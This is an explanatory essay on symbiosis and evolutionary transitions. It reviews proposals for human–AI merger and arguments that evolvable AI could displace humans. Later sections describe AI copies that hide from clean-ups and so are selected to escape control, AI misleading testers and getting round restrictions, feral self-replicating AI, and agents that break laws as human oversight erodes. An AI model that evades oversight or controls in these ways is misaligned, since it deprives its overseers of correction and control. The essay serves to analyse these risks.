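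Vertical transmission, the passing of symbionts from parent to offspring, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a host to become dependent on them. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* picks up its bacteria from seawater in every generation and can't live without them. Aphids pass the defensive bacterium *Regiella* to their young very reliably, yet they suffer no appreciable harm when researchers remove it. Vertical transmission may still be necessary for a complete merger, since no known organelle relies on infecting new hosts in each generation.

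In *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019) try to separate two explanations of why vertical transmission favours cooperation. One is that it ties the symbiont's success to the host's. The other is that it tends to fill each host with closely related symbionts, which gain less by competing with one another. The distinction matters when many unrelated strains pass to the offspring together, because each strain has a stake in the host's success but can still gain by multiplying at the expense of the others.

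### Limiting conflict

By Hamilton's rule, helping even a distant relative can be worthwhile if the benefit is large enough. West and colleagues argue that a larger benefit can't make up for low relatedness in the same way when a group is turning into an organism, because its members then have to agree on nearly everything. Otherwise they waste effort competing over reproduction. In *Melipona* bees, for instance, 5–14% of individuals try to become queens, far more than a colony needs. Honeybee workers largely avoid this kind of conflict by destroying eggs that other workers lay, so workers gain little by laying their own.

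Among unrelated partners, the host may limit conflict for its own immediate benefit. *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* models a host whose different strains of bacteria spend resources on poisoning one another. A host that lets in fewer strains, or passes fewer to its young, gets healthier symbionts straight away. The remaining bacteria are closer relatives, which later favours bacteria that help the host more. This suggests that hosts can create some of the conditions for absorption themselves. But real bacteria may fight most at intermediate levels of relatedness, in which case a host with very mixed strains could make the fighting worse by reducing the mix slightly.

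Control by one partner may have a similar effect. Turney (2022), in *Evolution of Symbiosis in the Game of Life*, tested this in a computer simulation on a grid of squares that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Patterns competed to grow, and some fused into units with several parts. Over 40 runs and 800,000 simulated organisms, the fitter fused units were more likely to have one part in control and to have parts that grew better together than apart, and their parts interacted more. Turney chose these three features because biologists had described them in real symbioses. The simulation shows that they can arise under very simple rules, but the patterns have no metabolism and can't represent most of the ways living partners exploit each other.

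A group with little conflict doesn't necessarily become an organism, because its members may still be able to reproduce alone, as social aphids can. A group can also become an organism while some conflict remains, as male sterility in plants shows.

### How selection can begin before the whole can reproduce

These conditions help explain how a partnership that already reproduces as a unit can improve. Natural selection among groups can't explain how groups first gained the ability to reproduce, because it requires groups that already reproduce.

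Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, propose that the environment can at first give groups of cells a way to reproduce. In their mathematical model, food comes in separate patches, and a single cell founds the population in each. The cells divide until the food runs out, then start to die. At a fixed time, something such as wind or a tide carries single cells to fresh patches, and patches with more living cells send out more founders. The populations vary, reproduce and resemble the ones they came from, like the mats of bacteria around reeds in a pond.

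Whether faster or slower growth evolves depends on when the cells are carried off. In the simulated example, the population in a patch peaked at 16.5 units of time. When dispersal came at 10 units, while the cells were still multiplying, faster growth evolved. When it came at 30, the fast growers had used up their food and mostly died, so patches of slower growers sent out more founders. Over 200 rounds, slow growth evolved even though fast growers always outcompeted slow growers within a patch. Diseases can face a similar limit, since a germ that kills its host before spreading dies with the host.

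Black and colleagues then added a second type of cell that used food but could not divide or travel. Selection removed these cells when they did nothing useful, but they persisted when they helped the others disperse and dispersal came late. In that case, the chance that a division produced one settled at about 8%. This is a simple version of the division between body and germline, and it suggests that such a division evolves more easily when selection favours lasting a long time as well as growing fast.

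The patches are not organisms. If the food were spread evenly, the group-level selection would stop at once, much as the new partnership between fungus and bacterium broke down after researchers stopped sorting the spores. To become an organism, the group has to evolve its own ways of doing what the environment did for it. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the bacteria took a small step in this direction by evolving a genetic switch between their two forms. Black and colleagues think suitable conditions are probably rare in nature, which could explain why such transitions are rare. Their idea is one proposal among several, and *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* reports little agreement among researchers about what starts or completes a transition.

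Most work on scaffolding concerns related organisms, but the idea can also apply to unrelated ones. *Individuality Through Ecology* points out that one partner can be the scaffold for another. For example, a host cell keeps its bacteria apart from those in other hosts and distributes them between its daughter cells when it divides.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours they picked the 30 wells in which the mix was closest to equal, started two new wells from each, and discarded the rest. After 35 rounds, the selected wells still contained both colours. In a control where the researchers picked wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over in every well.

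Selection on whole communities can therefore hold back a type that would win within each of them. But the two strains were genetically the same apart from their colour, so they are a poor model of unrelated partners. Rainey expects continued selection to make the strains interact in ways that keep the mix stable without the researchers' help, but the experiment had not shown this by round 35.

### Upkeep and substitutes

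What a partner costs matters only in comparison with what it provides and what else is available. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose that an older agent provides services worth 10 and costs 3 to maintain, so the newcomer gains

10 − 3 = 7.

The newcomer would gain only 2 from the best other use of the same resources, so it does better to keep the older agent. Then a substitute appears that would bring a net gain of 8, even after subtracting the resources needed to switch. The newcomer now does better to drop the older agent, although that agent is as useful as before and needs no more resources.

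Dependence can protect the older agent by making a switch less worthwhile. If switching took 2 more from the newcomer's gain, the substitute would bring a gain of only 6, and the newcomer would keep the older agent. Reducing upkeep from 3 to 1 would also be enough, because the older agent would then bring a gain of 9.

American farmers made roughly this comparison when they bought tractors. Natural selection can't compare options in advance and can only favour variants that already exist, so a cicada can't lose *Hodgkinia* until it has a replacement. An inferior partner can survive for millions of years because the host has no workable way to switch to a better one. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* could lose their mitochondria once they had acquired bacterial genes that could do the mitochondria's last essential job.

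Something that needs a lot of upkeep can still be kept if it is valuable enough. Cattle need enormous amounts of feed and land, but people keep them because they value the milk and meat even more. Something that needs almost no upkeep can persist without being useful, as most of the Neanderthal DNA in living people seems to do.

Depending on something that has no substitute doesn't by itself lead to absorption. West and colleagues give the example of a lion, which depends on zebras, which depend on grass. Lions have no substitute for prey, but zebras have not become part of lions. Many organisms depend on others that they eat or live alongside, but remain separate from them because their reproduction is not tied together.

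The keep-or-replace calculation also covers only the newcomer's interests. It can explain why people stopped breeding so many working horses, but it leaves out how well the horses lived and what happened to them afterwards. It also assumes the newcomer controls the outcome, but insects with decaying symbionts do not control it.

### Refuges

Some older agents survived without meeting any of these conditions. Anaerobes were of no use to cyanobacteria, but they survived in deep mud, a large refuge that has lasted for billions of years.

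Other refuges were less secure, such as Tasmania for the thylacine and small southern farms for mules. A refuge is safer if the newcomer can't enter it than if entering just isn't worthwhile yet.

Slow-breeding animals also need larger refuges than microbes do. A small island could hold more bacteria than there have ever been mammals, but it may hold only a few hundred large mammals. One bad winter or a new disease could kill too many of them for the population to recover.

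Refuges may make absorption less likely. A symbiont that can still live outside its host has an alternative when the host treats it badly, and selection outside the host preserves the genes it needs to live there. Lowe and colleagues expected this of the algae in *Paramecium*. Once a symbiont has lost those genes, as *Buchnera* has, it can no longer survive outside its host, even where its free-living relatives do.

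### How far the pattern can be trusted

The cases agree partly because of how absorption is defined. West and colleagues' test for a new individual requires dependence and little conflict, so every group that passes it has both. Vertical transmission is a less circular condition, because partners can have it without becoming one organism. But it may sometimes be a result of growing integration, since a host that already controls its symbionts can start passing them to its young.

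The experiments help with this problem because researchers changed the mode of transmission themselves. But the experiments lasted a limited number of generations and mostly measured harm and benefit, and none turned a free-living bacterium into an organelle. The comparison of 106 partnerships covers the longer term but can't establish cause, and its sample over-represents insects and under-represents marine animals. It also left out partnerships in which researchers couldn't remove the bacteria, which are probably among the most dependent. Fisher and colleagues think this omission makes their result on transmission conservative.

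The five cases are not independent. The cell that took in the first chloroplast already had mitochondria, and so did the ancestors of all five groups with complex bodies, one of which includes humans. If something about complex cells makes later mergers easier, much of the evidence for absorption may go back to one unusual event more than a billion years ago.

Absorption is also rare. Biologists recognise only about four organelles that came from bacteria, although bacteria have been encountering other cells for billions of years. Martin's comparison with all the bacteria and archaea that have ever lived gives a poor base rate, because most of those cells never came near a suitable host. It would be better to count only the bacteria that settled inside other cells, and measure the share whose descendants became organelles. Nobody knows that share, because most failed partnerships leave no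 trace.

Even if a condition holds in every known success, the successes alone don't show how likely success is when that condition is met. Suppose 10,000 lines of bacteria had passed from parent to offspring inside their hosts, and ten had become organelles. Someone who studied only those ten would find vertical transmission every time, although it led to an organelle in only one case in a thousand. Vertical transmission could still matter a great deal if no line without it had ever succeeded.

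Survivorship bias also distorts the comparison between absorption and elimination. Biologists can study absorbed lineages that still exist, but microbes that died out billions of years ago left almost no trace. Elimination therefore probably looks rarer in the older cases than it was, and nobody can say by how much. Extinctions caused by humans are easier to count because they are recent and the victims had large bones.

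## Proposals that humans and AI could merge into one evolutionary unit

Rainey, who also worked on the *Pseudomonas* experiment and on scaffolding, has made the most detailed argument that humans and AI could merge as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts. Nobody has yet seen this happen. Rainey has published three main versions of the argument since 2023, and they differ on whether the AI has to reproduce.

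### Children who inherit their parents' AI

Rainey's 2023 article first asks whether human groups could become organisms, as insect colonies did, and concludes that they almost certainly could not. Societies don't produce daughter societies that resemble them, as beehives produce daughter hives. One society may replace another, but Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. A government could in theory make groups reproduce by assigning people to them, letting people have children only within their group, and splitting every group that reached some target. Rainey thinks people would gain so much by breaking these rules that the groups could never last without outside force.

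He considers a merger with AI much more likely, because partners of different kinds mainly need a way to pass to the next generation together. In his thought experiment, the law requires everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its user. When people have a child, they copy what their devices have learned onto a new device for the child.

Humans already vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. The devices vary too, because each has learned from a different person, and the copying gives them offspring that resemble them. If the devices also affect how many children people raise, then pairs of human and device meet all three of Lewontin's requirements, and natural selection can act on the pair without anything entering the human genome. Some of this already happens. Parents hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions, and phones influence whom people date, how they look after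 their health and what they buy.

Rainey expects the pairs to need the law only at first. Pairs that work well together would leave more descendants, so people would come to depend on their devices as the devices already depend on people. Hammers also affect their owners' lives, but Rainey argues that a hammer and its owner can't adapt to each other nearly as fast as a person and a device can, because a hammer can hardly learn from its owner and respond.

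An experiment with yeast supports the idea that pairs can stop needing a scaffold. *Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators* (2026) describes yeast cells given two plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that copy themselves. One carried a red marker and the other a green one, so cells with both looked yellow. The yellow colour soon disappeared unless yellow cells were selected, and even under selection, yellow cells seldom had yellow offspring at first. Over 70 cycles, they began to have them reliably, because the two plasmids had joined with a third, which yeast carries naturally, to form a single plasmid. Selection on whole cells had therefore produced the heredity that such selection normally relies on.

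Seventy human generations would take about 1,750 years, if each lasts 25. Even strong selection is slow at that pace. Suppose that 1% of families have a type of inherited AI that leads them to raise 10% more children than other families do. The ratio of these families to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, so they become half the population after

ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations,

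or about 1,200 years. If developers replaced their AI systems every six months, they would get through 2,400 versions in that time.

In an essay that he also wrote in 2023, Rainey accepts that devices and operating systems will change quickly. He replies that only the learned part has to pass from parent to child. But the learned part then has to survive every change of system. If each upgrade preserved 95% of what an AI had inherited, 50 upgrades in one human generation would leave

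0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

or 8%. At 99% per upgrade, about 61% would survive. So the inheritance could work, but only if developers took care to preserve it.

Central control also weakens selection between families, which depends on differences between their AI systems. A company that sends the same update to every user makes those systems more alike. If the company finds a useful feature in one family's AI, it can give it to everyone the next day. Users may benefit, but the feature's spread no longer depends on how many children the first family has.

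Rainey worries that a state or a religious group could decide what the inherited AI contains and use it to steer people's behaviour. If a single government gave everyone the same AI, a merger would be less likely, because selection would have little variation among the AI systems to act on. Several rival groups, each with its own system, would leave more variation. Rainey also asks whether children should inherit AI from one parent or both. The analogy with mitochondria suggests one, because two unrelated sets of AI in one child could compete.

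### A single AI for everyone

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion piece in the journal *PNAS*, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg replaced the family devices with one worldwide system, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It could emerge without anyone planning it, if economic competition favoured whichever AI systems fitted best into people's lives, until AI was advising and mediating almost everywhere.

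Rainey and Hochberg suggest that, in the extreme case, AI would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while humans would provide reproduction, energy and bodies. They compare this to the origin of the complex cell, but admit that the comparison is imperfect because the microbes that merged came from separate lineages, whereas people built AI themselves, just as they developed agriculture and language.

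The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what the two biologists see as early signs of such a merger. AI already affects people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. Humans train AI, which then changes how humans behave. As people use AI to remember, decide and coordinate, they may find it harder to manage without it.

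These are signs of influence and dependence, which can become very strong without any merger. Most city dwellers would be in serious trouble within days if the electricity failed, but nobody thinks people and the power grid are turning into one organism. Families don't have their own grids to pass on to their children, and a family with a better grid doesn't found a new line of families and grids.

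Shi (2026) responds to the *PNAS* article in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, arguing that people and AI could come to think together more closely without forming a new unit of selection. Shi grades this closeness in five levels.

| How people use AI | What it involves | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool | The user could drop it without changing how they think | Current tools |
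| As a support | AI organises or retrieves information, but the person keeps the goals and judgement | Common |
| In a lasting routine | Each side's next step regularly depends on the other's | Emerging |
| With a shared history | Joint records shape what both do later | Possible with some AI agents |
| As one thinking system | Both maintain and revise the same memories of events, in line with the person's goals | Not established |

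Heavy use doesn't by itself move anyone up this scale. A driver may be lost without satellite navigation, but it is still only a support. Shi would want evidence, for example, that a person's recollections change the AI's record and that the AI's retrieval measurably changes what the person later remembers. Even a pair that reached the top level could end with the person's death, and if no child inherited the arrangement, natural selection could not act on it.

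### Tools that become parts

Rainey returned to the question in 2026, this time starting from the fact that humans made their own possible partner. He calls a transition "autogenic" if a lineage generates the new component itself and then comes to inherit it as part of a larger individual. He thinks people could easily overlook such a transition because the component would look like a tool at first.

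Most things that a lineage produces never merge with it into a new evolutionary unit. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, the extra copy may change how the cell works but remains part of the same organism. Tools and language have changed human evolution without becoming parts of a new individual. Transmissible cancers instead left the bodies that produced them.

Rainey's closest biological example of a complete autogenic transition is a group in which cheating cells become the seeds of new groups, as in the *Pseudomonas* mats. But those cells are close relatives of the rest of the group, so he still classes the transition as fraternal. He gives no example of a species that made an object and then merged with it. The biological record therefore provides no direct precedent for such a merger, though this doesn't rule one out. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of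 an individual?* (2026) stresses that his paper only sets out how to recognise a merger and does not predict one.

He describes three routes by which humans and AI might approach this point.

**Persistent AI that does not reproduce** is the worldwide system described in the *PNAS* article. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. Developers retrain them, and each version keeps improvements from the last. He likens this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Such a system could change which people do well and have children, but it would not create a new individual, because the human-AI combination would not reproduce.

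A single AI connected to eight billion people would form one very large system. It could last or break down, but it couldn't be fitter than its rivals if it had none, and it would leave no daughter systems to inherit its strengths. The people in it would still reproduce separately. They might adapt to it over many generations without merging with it, much as some populations that kept dairy animals evolved the ability to digest milk as adults without merging with the animals.

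Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems. People's evolutionary success would then depend on their AI, which could act as a scaffold for a later transition. He still places such arrangements largely outside full individuality until the combination itself reproduces. He and Hochberg were less cautious in 2025, when they suggested that a non-replicating AI could become the centre of a new evolutionary individual.

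**AI lineages that reproduce.** In this scenario, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve on their own, then form partnerships with humans, as two kinds of microbe partnered with each other before the complex cell evolved. Rainey warns that such lineages could evolve interests that conflict with ours. The partners would need ways to police each other or to choose whom they work with. He expects the result to resemble a mutualism, in which both sides benefit and keep some independence.

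The difference in speed matters more here than in the thought experiment with family devices. An AI lineage that copied itself once a week would go through about 1,300 generations in 25 years. Bacteria also reproduce much faster than their insect hosts, but those passed from parent to offspring still reach new hosts only when the insect breeds. An AI that can spread over a network can reach new users without its current user having a child, so its success need not depend on that user's.

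**AI that children inherit.** Rainey considers the 2023 thought experiment, in which children inherit an AI, the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. He contrasts the AI with a beaver's dam, which can outlast the beaver and affect later generations but typically remains part of their surroundings. An inherited AI would take part in the child's development, and the child would pass it on in turn. He thinks this route and the one with reproducing AI could have the same result, since in both the combination of human and AI has descendants.

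### Businesses that copy themselves

Human generations would matter much less if companies were the units that reproduced. Companies already vary and compete, but they seldom have offspring. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring an organisation's structure. AI agents could make both much cheaper. Once the agents had learned a firm's routines by working with its staff, someone could copy them into a new firm, which would hire and train people where needed. The new firm would resemble its parent, so firms would form lineages, and only those that earned enough could found others.

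Schönfeldt, at the University of Vienna, calls the results preliminary. They are theoretical, and the argument depends on mixed teams of humans and AI eventually outperforming all-human teams. Rainey, who credits Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures, includes a similar scenario in his 2026 paper. He adds that firms would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines.

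This is the most plausible of the proposals in one respect, because it needs no new law about children and one firm could start another within months. Fast-food chains already do something similar with an operating manual. However, a chain's owners may undermine the evolutionary part of the proposal, because if one branch does better, they can copy its AI into all the others. The differences between branches then disappear without any branch failing.

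In such a lineage, a new firm would inherit its AI from its parent firm but recruit its people from outside, after someone else had raised them. The giant tubeworm also acquires its bacteria from outside, but it can't live without them, whereas a firm might be able to replace its people with AI and still found new firms. A lineage of human–AI firms could therefore evolve by natural selection while its human part shrank to nothing.

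### AI as the latest of many symbioses

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, thinks mergers are far more common than the short list of major transitions suggests. He discusses this view with Bratton in the public conversation *What Is Intelligence?*. He counts as mergers the partnership between termites and the microbes that digest wood for them, and every case in which a virus's genes have become a permanent part of an animal's genome. He argues that technologies combine in the same way. For example, people could make a spear only after they had stone points to tie to a stick. Each combination provides a new part for later ones, so he thinks large combinations should arrive faster and faster. He expects humans and AI to form the next one.

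Agüera y Arcas bases this partly on computer experiments. The Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* describes one in which random strings of bytes interacted in a simple programming language with eight instructions. After a few million interactions, programs appeared that copied themselves, and they then grew more complex. He takes this as evidence that cooperation between parts drives complexity. But the experiment is about how reproduction can begin. Humans already reproduce and developers already copy AI systems, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the two would start to reproduce together.

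When Bratton asked what would make humans and AI a new stage, Agüera y Arcas answered "how big a deal it is on a planetary scale", and said the Industrial Revolution was a bigger deal than termites. AI may well meet that standard. But the Industrial Revolution didn't turn people and steam engines into an organism, so a symbiosis in this broad sense can be enormous without absorbing anyone.

Agüera y Arcas also expects humans to survive, because "everything persists". Bacteria survived the rise of complex cells, and animals' guts gave them new places to live. He regards the fear of replacement as a habit of thought that comes from animals that fight over rank. He acknowledges that Earth's history includes die-offs and collapses but thinks they don't change the general pattern.

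The pattern holds for very large groups such as bacteria but not for particular lineages, and humans are a single species. Most of the largest land mammals that our ancestors met are extinct, although mammals as a group persist. Replacement also doesn't require a fight over rank, as the decline of working horses shows.

### Humans and AI as cells of one body

Softmax, a company co-founded by Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, models its approach to AI alignment on multicellular bodies. It hopes that AI systems and people can learn to act as parts of a shared whole, as cells do, and calls this organic alignment. Much other alignment work tries to make a system follow rules or pursue goals that its developers have chosen. Shear has compared failures of organic alignment to cancer.

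The cells of a body, however, share nearly all their genes, which gives them a reason to cooperate that humans and AI lack. The nearest equivalent would be many copies of one AI model. If developers or natural selection favoured models that spread widely, these copies would have much the same reason to help one another, but not to help humans. A union of humans and AI would have to be an egalitarian transition, so each side would need its own reason to help.

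Bodies also destroy many of their faulty cells, so they are a strange example of alignment without control. The cancer comparison is apt, but an ordinary cancer dies with its host. A faulty AI that had spread through a society would outlast the people using it, unless someone had kept a clean earlier version and could persuade everyone to go back to it.

An essay on the web forum LessWrong goes further and calls merger the only stable arrangement between humans and AI. Biology gives little support for this claim, since legumes and their root bacteria cooperate as separate organisms, and anaerobes have survived for billions of years in oxygen-free refuges. Mergers can also be unstable, as shown by the cicadas that replaced their bacterial partner *Hodgkinia*. A merger ties the partners' fates together only if neither can replace the other.

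### What merged humans would lose

If humans and AI did merge, Rainey expects that humans would lose independence, because the parts have done so in every known evolutionary transition. Humans might also end up with the lesser role, as the ancestor of mitochondria did. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the partner that starts a transition will end up in charge. Having created AI would not protect humans, because selection on the merged unit does not depend on where its parts came from.

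Rainey and Hochberg imagine a merged unit in which AI handles information and humans provide energy and children. The history of mitochondria is one reason to take the comparison seriously. Genes moved mostly from the bacteria to the host, which could survive the death of one of its bacteria. Similarly, an AI that serves a million people can lose any one of them and keep what it has learned from the rest, while a person who loses a long-used AI may lose part of their memory and habits with it. If knowledge moved from people to the AI, they would depend on it more than it depended on any one of them. Unlike the bacteria, though, people can see what is happening and could respond, for example by keeping their own copies of important records or refusing to hand over certain decisions.

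Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many great evolutionary transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but eventually produced more complex and stable forms of life.

He is right that losing autonomy need not make life worse. People who live under laws give up some freedom and often gain safety. But the stability he mentions belongs to the whole, and we can't infer from it how the parts fare. Nobody minds what happened to the ancestor of the mitochondrion, because there is no reason to think it could suffer or miss anything. Humans can do both, so cattle, which can also suffer, are a closer comparison.

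Whether merged humans lived well would depend on what the combination needed from them. Selection would tend to keep people healthy and curious if the combination did better with such people, but if it needed only their children or their obedience, selection would not protect anything else about them. The business version is discouraging because Rainey expects firms to favour people who comply.

Rainey thinks people today would probably be horrified by such a merger, while visitors from another planet might marvel at it. The merged humans, he suggests, would have little awareness of how their ancestors had lived. They might be content, and that would count for something, but they could hardly judge whether they had lost anything important, because they would have nothing to compare their lives with.

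According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*, the two biologists find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and they want people to steer it towards cooperation while preserving human agency. heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that they doubt existing tools can do this at the speed AI is developing. Steering towards cooperation may also conflict with preserving human agency. If parts always lose autonomy in a full transition, preserving human agency means stopping before the merger is complete.

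In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that evolution need not keep producing beings whose lives are worth having. In one of his scenarios, digital minds compete for work and hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better. Eventually nothing conscious may remain, although the economy keeps growing. In another, the minds stay conscious but spend all their time working, because those that stop for friendship, music or jokes lose to those that don't.

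This could happen to a merged human and AI as easily as to an AI alone. The human part might survive for thousands of generations while selection removed whatever did not help the combination compete. Play and affection might last if people happened to work badly without them. Bostrom's remedy was coordination by a world order strong enough to stop competition from favoring the wrong traits. Such a power could protect what people value, but it could also dictate what every child's AI contained, which is the kind of manipulation Rainey fears.

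## Arguments that AI would displace humans, and the replies

A merger would at least keep humans part of whatever evolved next. Other researchers fear that AI will evolve separately and displace humans. Hendrycks made an early version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will largely decide which AI systems get copied, whatever their designers intended. He also argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish agents, meaning agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

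He imagines companies giving AI agents goals and rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, plus a few profitable illegal things, so it tends to win and other companies copy it. Human oversight erodes in a similar way, because a company that stops checking its AI saves money and may see no harm for months. Eventually AI systems develop the next AI systems, perhaps revising their code thousands of times an hour. At 1,000 revisions an hour, about 700 million AI generations would fit into an 80-year human life.

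The example supports the first claim better than the second. An agent that breaks the law to raise its owner's profits may do great harm, but it is still serving its owner. As long as companies choose which AI to copy, selection favours AI that is useful to them. Selection could favour AI that is useful only to itself once AI can spread without pleasing anyone. Hendrycks expects this to happen when AI designs its own successors, and most of the later debate is about how close that point is.

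### What would make AI evolvable

In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller and colleagues ask when AI could evolve on its own. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They consider evolvability a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, because a system could become evolvable, and dangerous, long before it reached that level.

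AI already meets Lewontin's three requirements for evolution in a loose sense. Anyone who has a model's files can copy them. Developers vary a model by training it further or merging it with another, the copies inherit the changes, and people use some versions more than others. But recipes and car designs also evolve in this sense, and people don't fear them. Müller and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve.

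In the breeder scenario, humans choose what gets copied. A project called AutoML-Zero, for instance, bred short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. In the ecological scenario, humans don't control copying or selection, and whatever spreads best becomes common.

The clearest example of the ecological scenario is Tierra, a digital world created more than 30 years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how the ecologist Tom Ray let small self-copying programs compete there for memory and processor time. Some programs lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead, which made them parasites. Their hosts evolved resistance. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites, and when cooperative programs appeared, cheats invaded them.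 None of these programs was intelligent, so Tierra is good evidence that blind selection can produce selfish software. Because Ray removed human selection from the start, it provides little evidence about how likely AI is to escape that selection.

Modern AI could also evolve faster than anything in Tierra. An AI might write useful code on purpose instead of relying on random mutation, or take it from public libraries, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can already reproduce itself with heritable variation, provided that its surroundings run and train it, as a cell copies a virus. But a lineage could end up copying itself perfectly, which would leave no variation and stop its evolution.

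Müller and colleagues don't claim that today's AI has reached the ecological scenario. People still maintain the machines it runs on, and company policies still limit how it spreads. Rana and Singh (2026) responded to their paper in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, which proposes checking each AI deployment for five properties.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| It can make copies | An agent starts new instances of itself |
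| The copies keep its changes | They inherit its memory, instructions or code |
| It varies | It rewrites its own tools, or people merge it with other models |
| It faces selection | Some versions earn more, please more users or avoid removal |
| It can act on its surroundings | It can use a browser, cloud computers or robots |

One proposed test is whether an AI system can become a lineage. A mediocre model with a cloud account and persistent memory might pass this test when a very capable model fails it.

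### Why control might fail

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will select for AI that escapes control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an AI are spreading across computer networks, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. A clean-up deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones remain, so the hidden share has risen from 0.01% to about 5%. If the survivors multiply back to a million in the same proportions and the same clean-up runs again, about 96% of the remaining copies will be the hidden type.

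This is why the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. But imperfect control can work if it comes early. If only 100 ordinary copies existed, the same clean-up would have about a 90% chance of deleting them all. Similarly, doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once because a virus that already resists all of them is very unlikely to be present.

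One problem with the breeder scenario is that AI may become harder to control as the breeding succeeds. Breeding cows for more milk does not make them better at escaping, so farmers could do it for thousands of years without losing control of their cattle. AI developers breed for intelligence, which may also help a system to recognise tests, mislead the people running them and find gaps in its restrictions.

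Displacement might not require superior intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Müller and colleagues point out that AI and humans use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take resources that people need to survive. A system that used a millionth of the world's electricity and doubled its use every year would need all of it in about 20 years.

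AI could keep doubling only if people kept building chips and power stations, as they do today, or if something else took over that work. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI that can maintain and extend its own hardware. Müller and colleagues also cite cyanobacteria as an example of unintended harm, but the evidence in that case supports a large loss of living space, and a mass extinction remains unproven.

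### The case that AI is domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that natural selection can act on AI but deny that this makes AI selfish. They argue that the result depends on which traits selection favours and who controls reproduction, and that the more control intelligent planners have over the process, the less it resembles the blind selection that gave animals their drives.

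Dogs descend from wolves but are far less dangerous to people, partly because breeders seldom let a dog that has attacked someone have puppies. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* treats control over reproduction as the test of domestication. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. By the same test, AI is thoroughly domesticated, because companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw, and their customers mostly want helpful, obedient AI.

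Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power with it, so someone would have to program that desire or thousands of generations of blind selection would have to produce it. He points to chess computers, which programmers have selected for skill for decades. They can now beat any grandmaster and are as easy to switch off as ever.

Chess computers do show that a machine can be skilled without being ambitious. But they are a weak test of whether people can control AI, because they can only choose moves. An AI agent that can write code, send messages and spend money has many more ways to get round a restriction, and it might do so just to finish a task.

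Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Once a company publishes a model's files, thousands of people can modify them, and some will select for addictive conversation or for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders with different tastes. If people breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

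Whose intentions did the damage hardly matters to the victims, but it matters more to the question of displacement, since an addictive AI that spreads by pleasing its users still needs users. AI bred to attack does not, and it could do lasting damage while serving its owner perfectly.

Boudry accepts that AI could be dangerous if it went feral, that is, if a domesticated lineage began to reproduce without human control. He thinks this will probably happen one day, through accident or malice. He compares feral AI to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct.

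There are exceptions, though. A skin fungus that spread around the world has probably wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians. Boudry himself mentions the large mammals that humans drove to extinction, but replies that they had no comparable defenders, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI working for us. This defence would work only if the domesticated systems stayed loyal and roughly kept up with the feral ones.

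### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry condensed his criticism into a commentary for *PNAS*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but called the assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* Evidence could help resolve some of their remaining disagreements.

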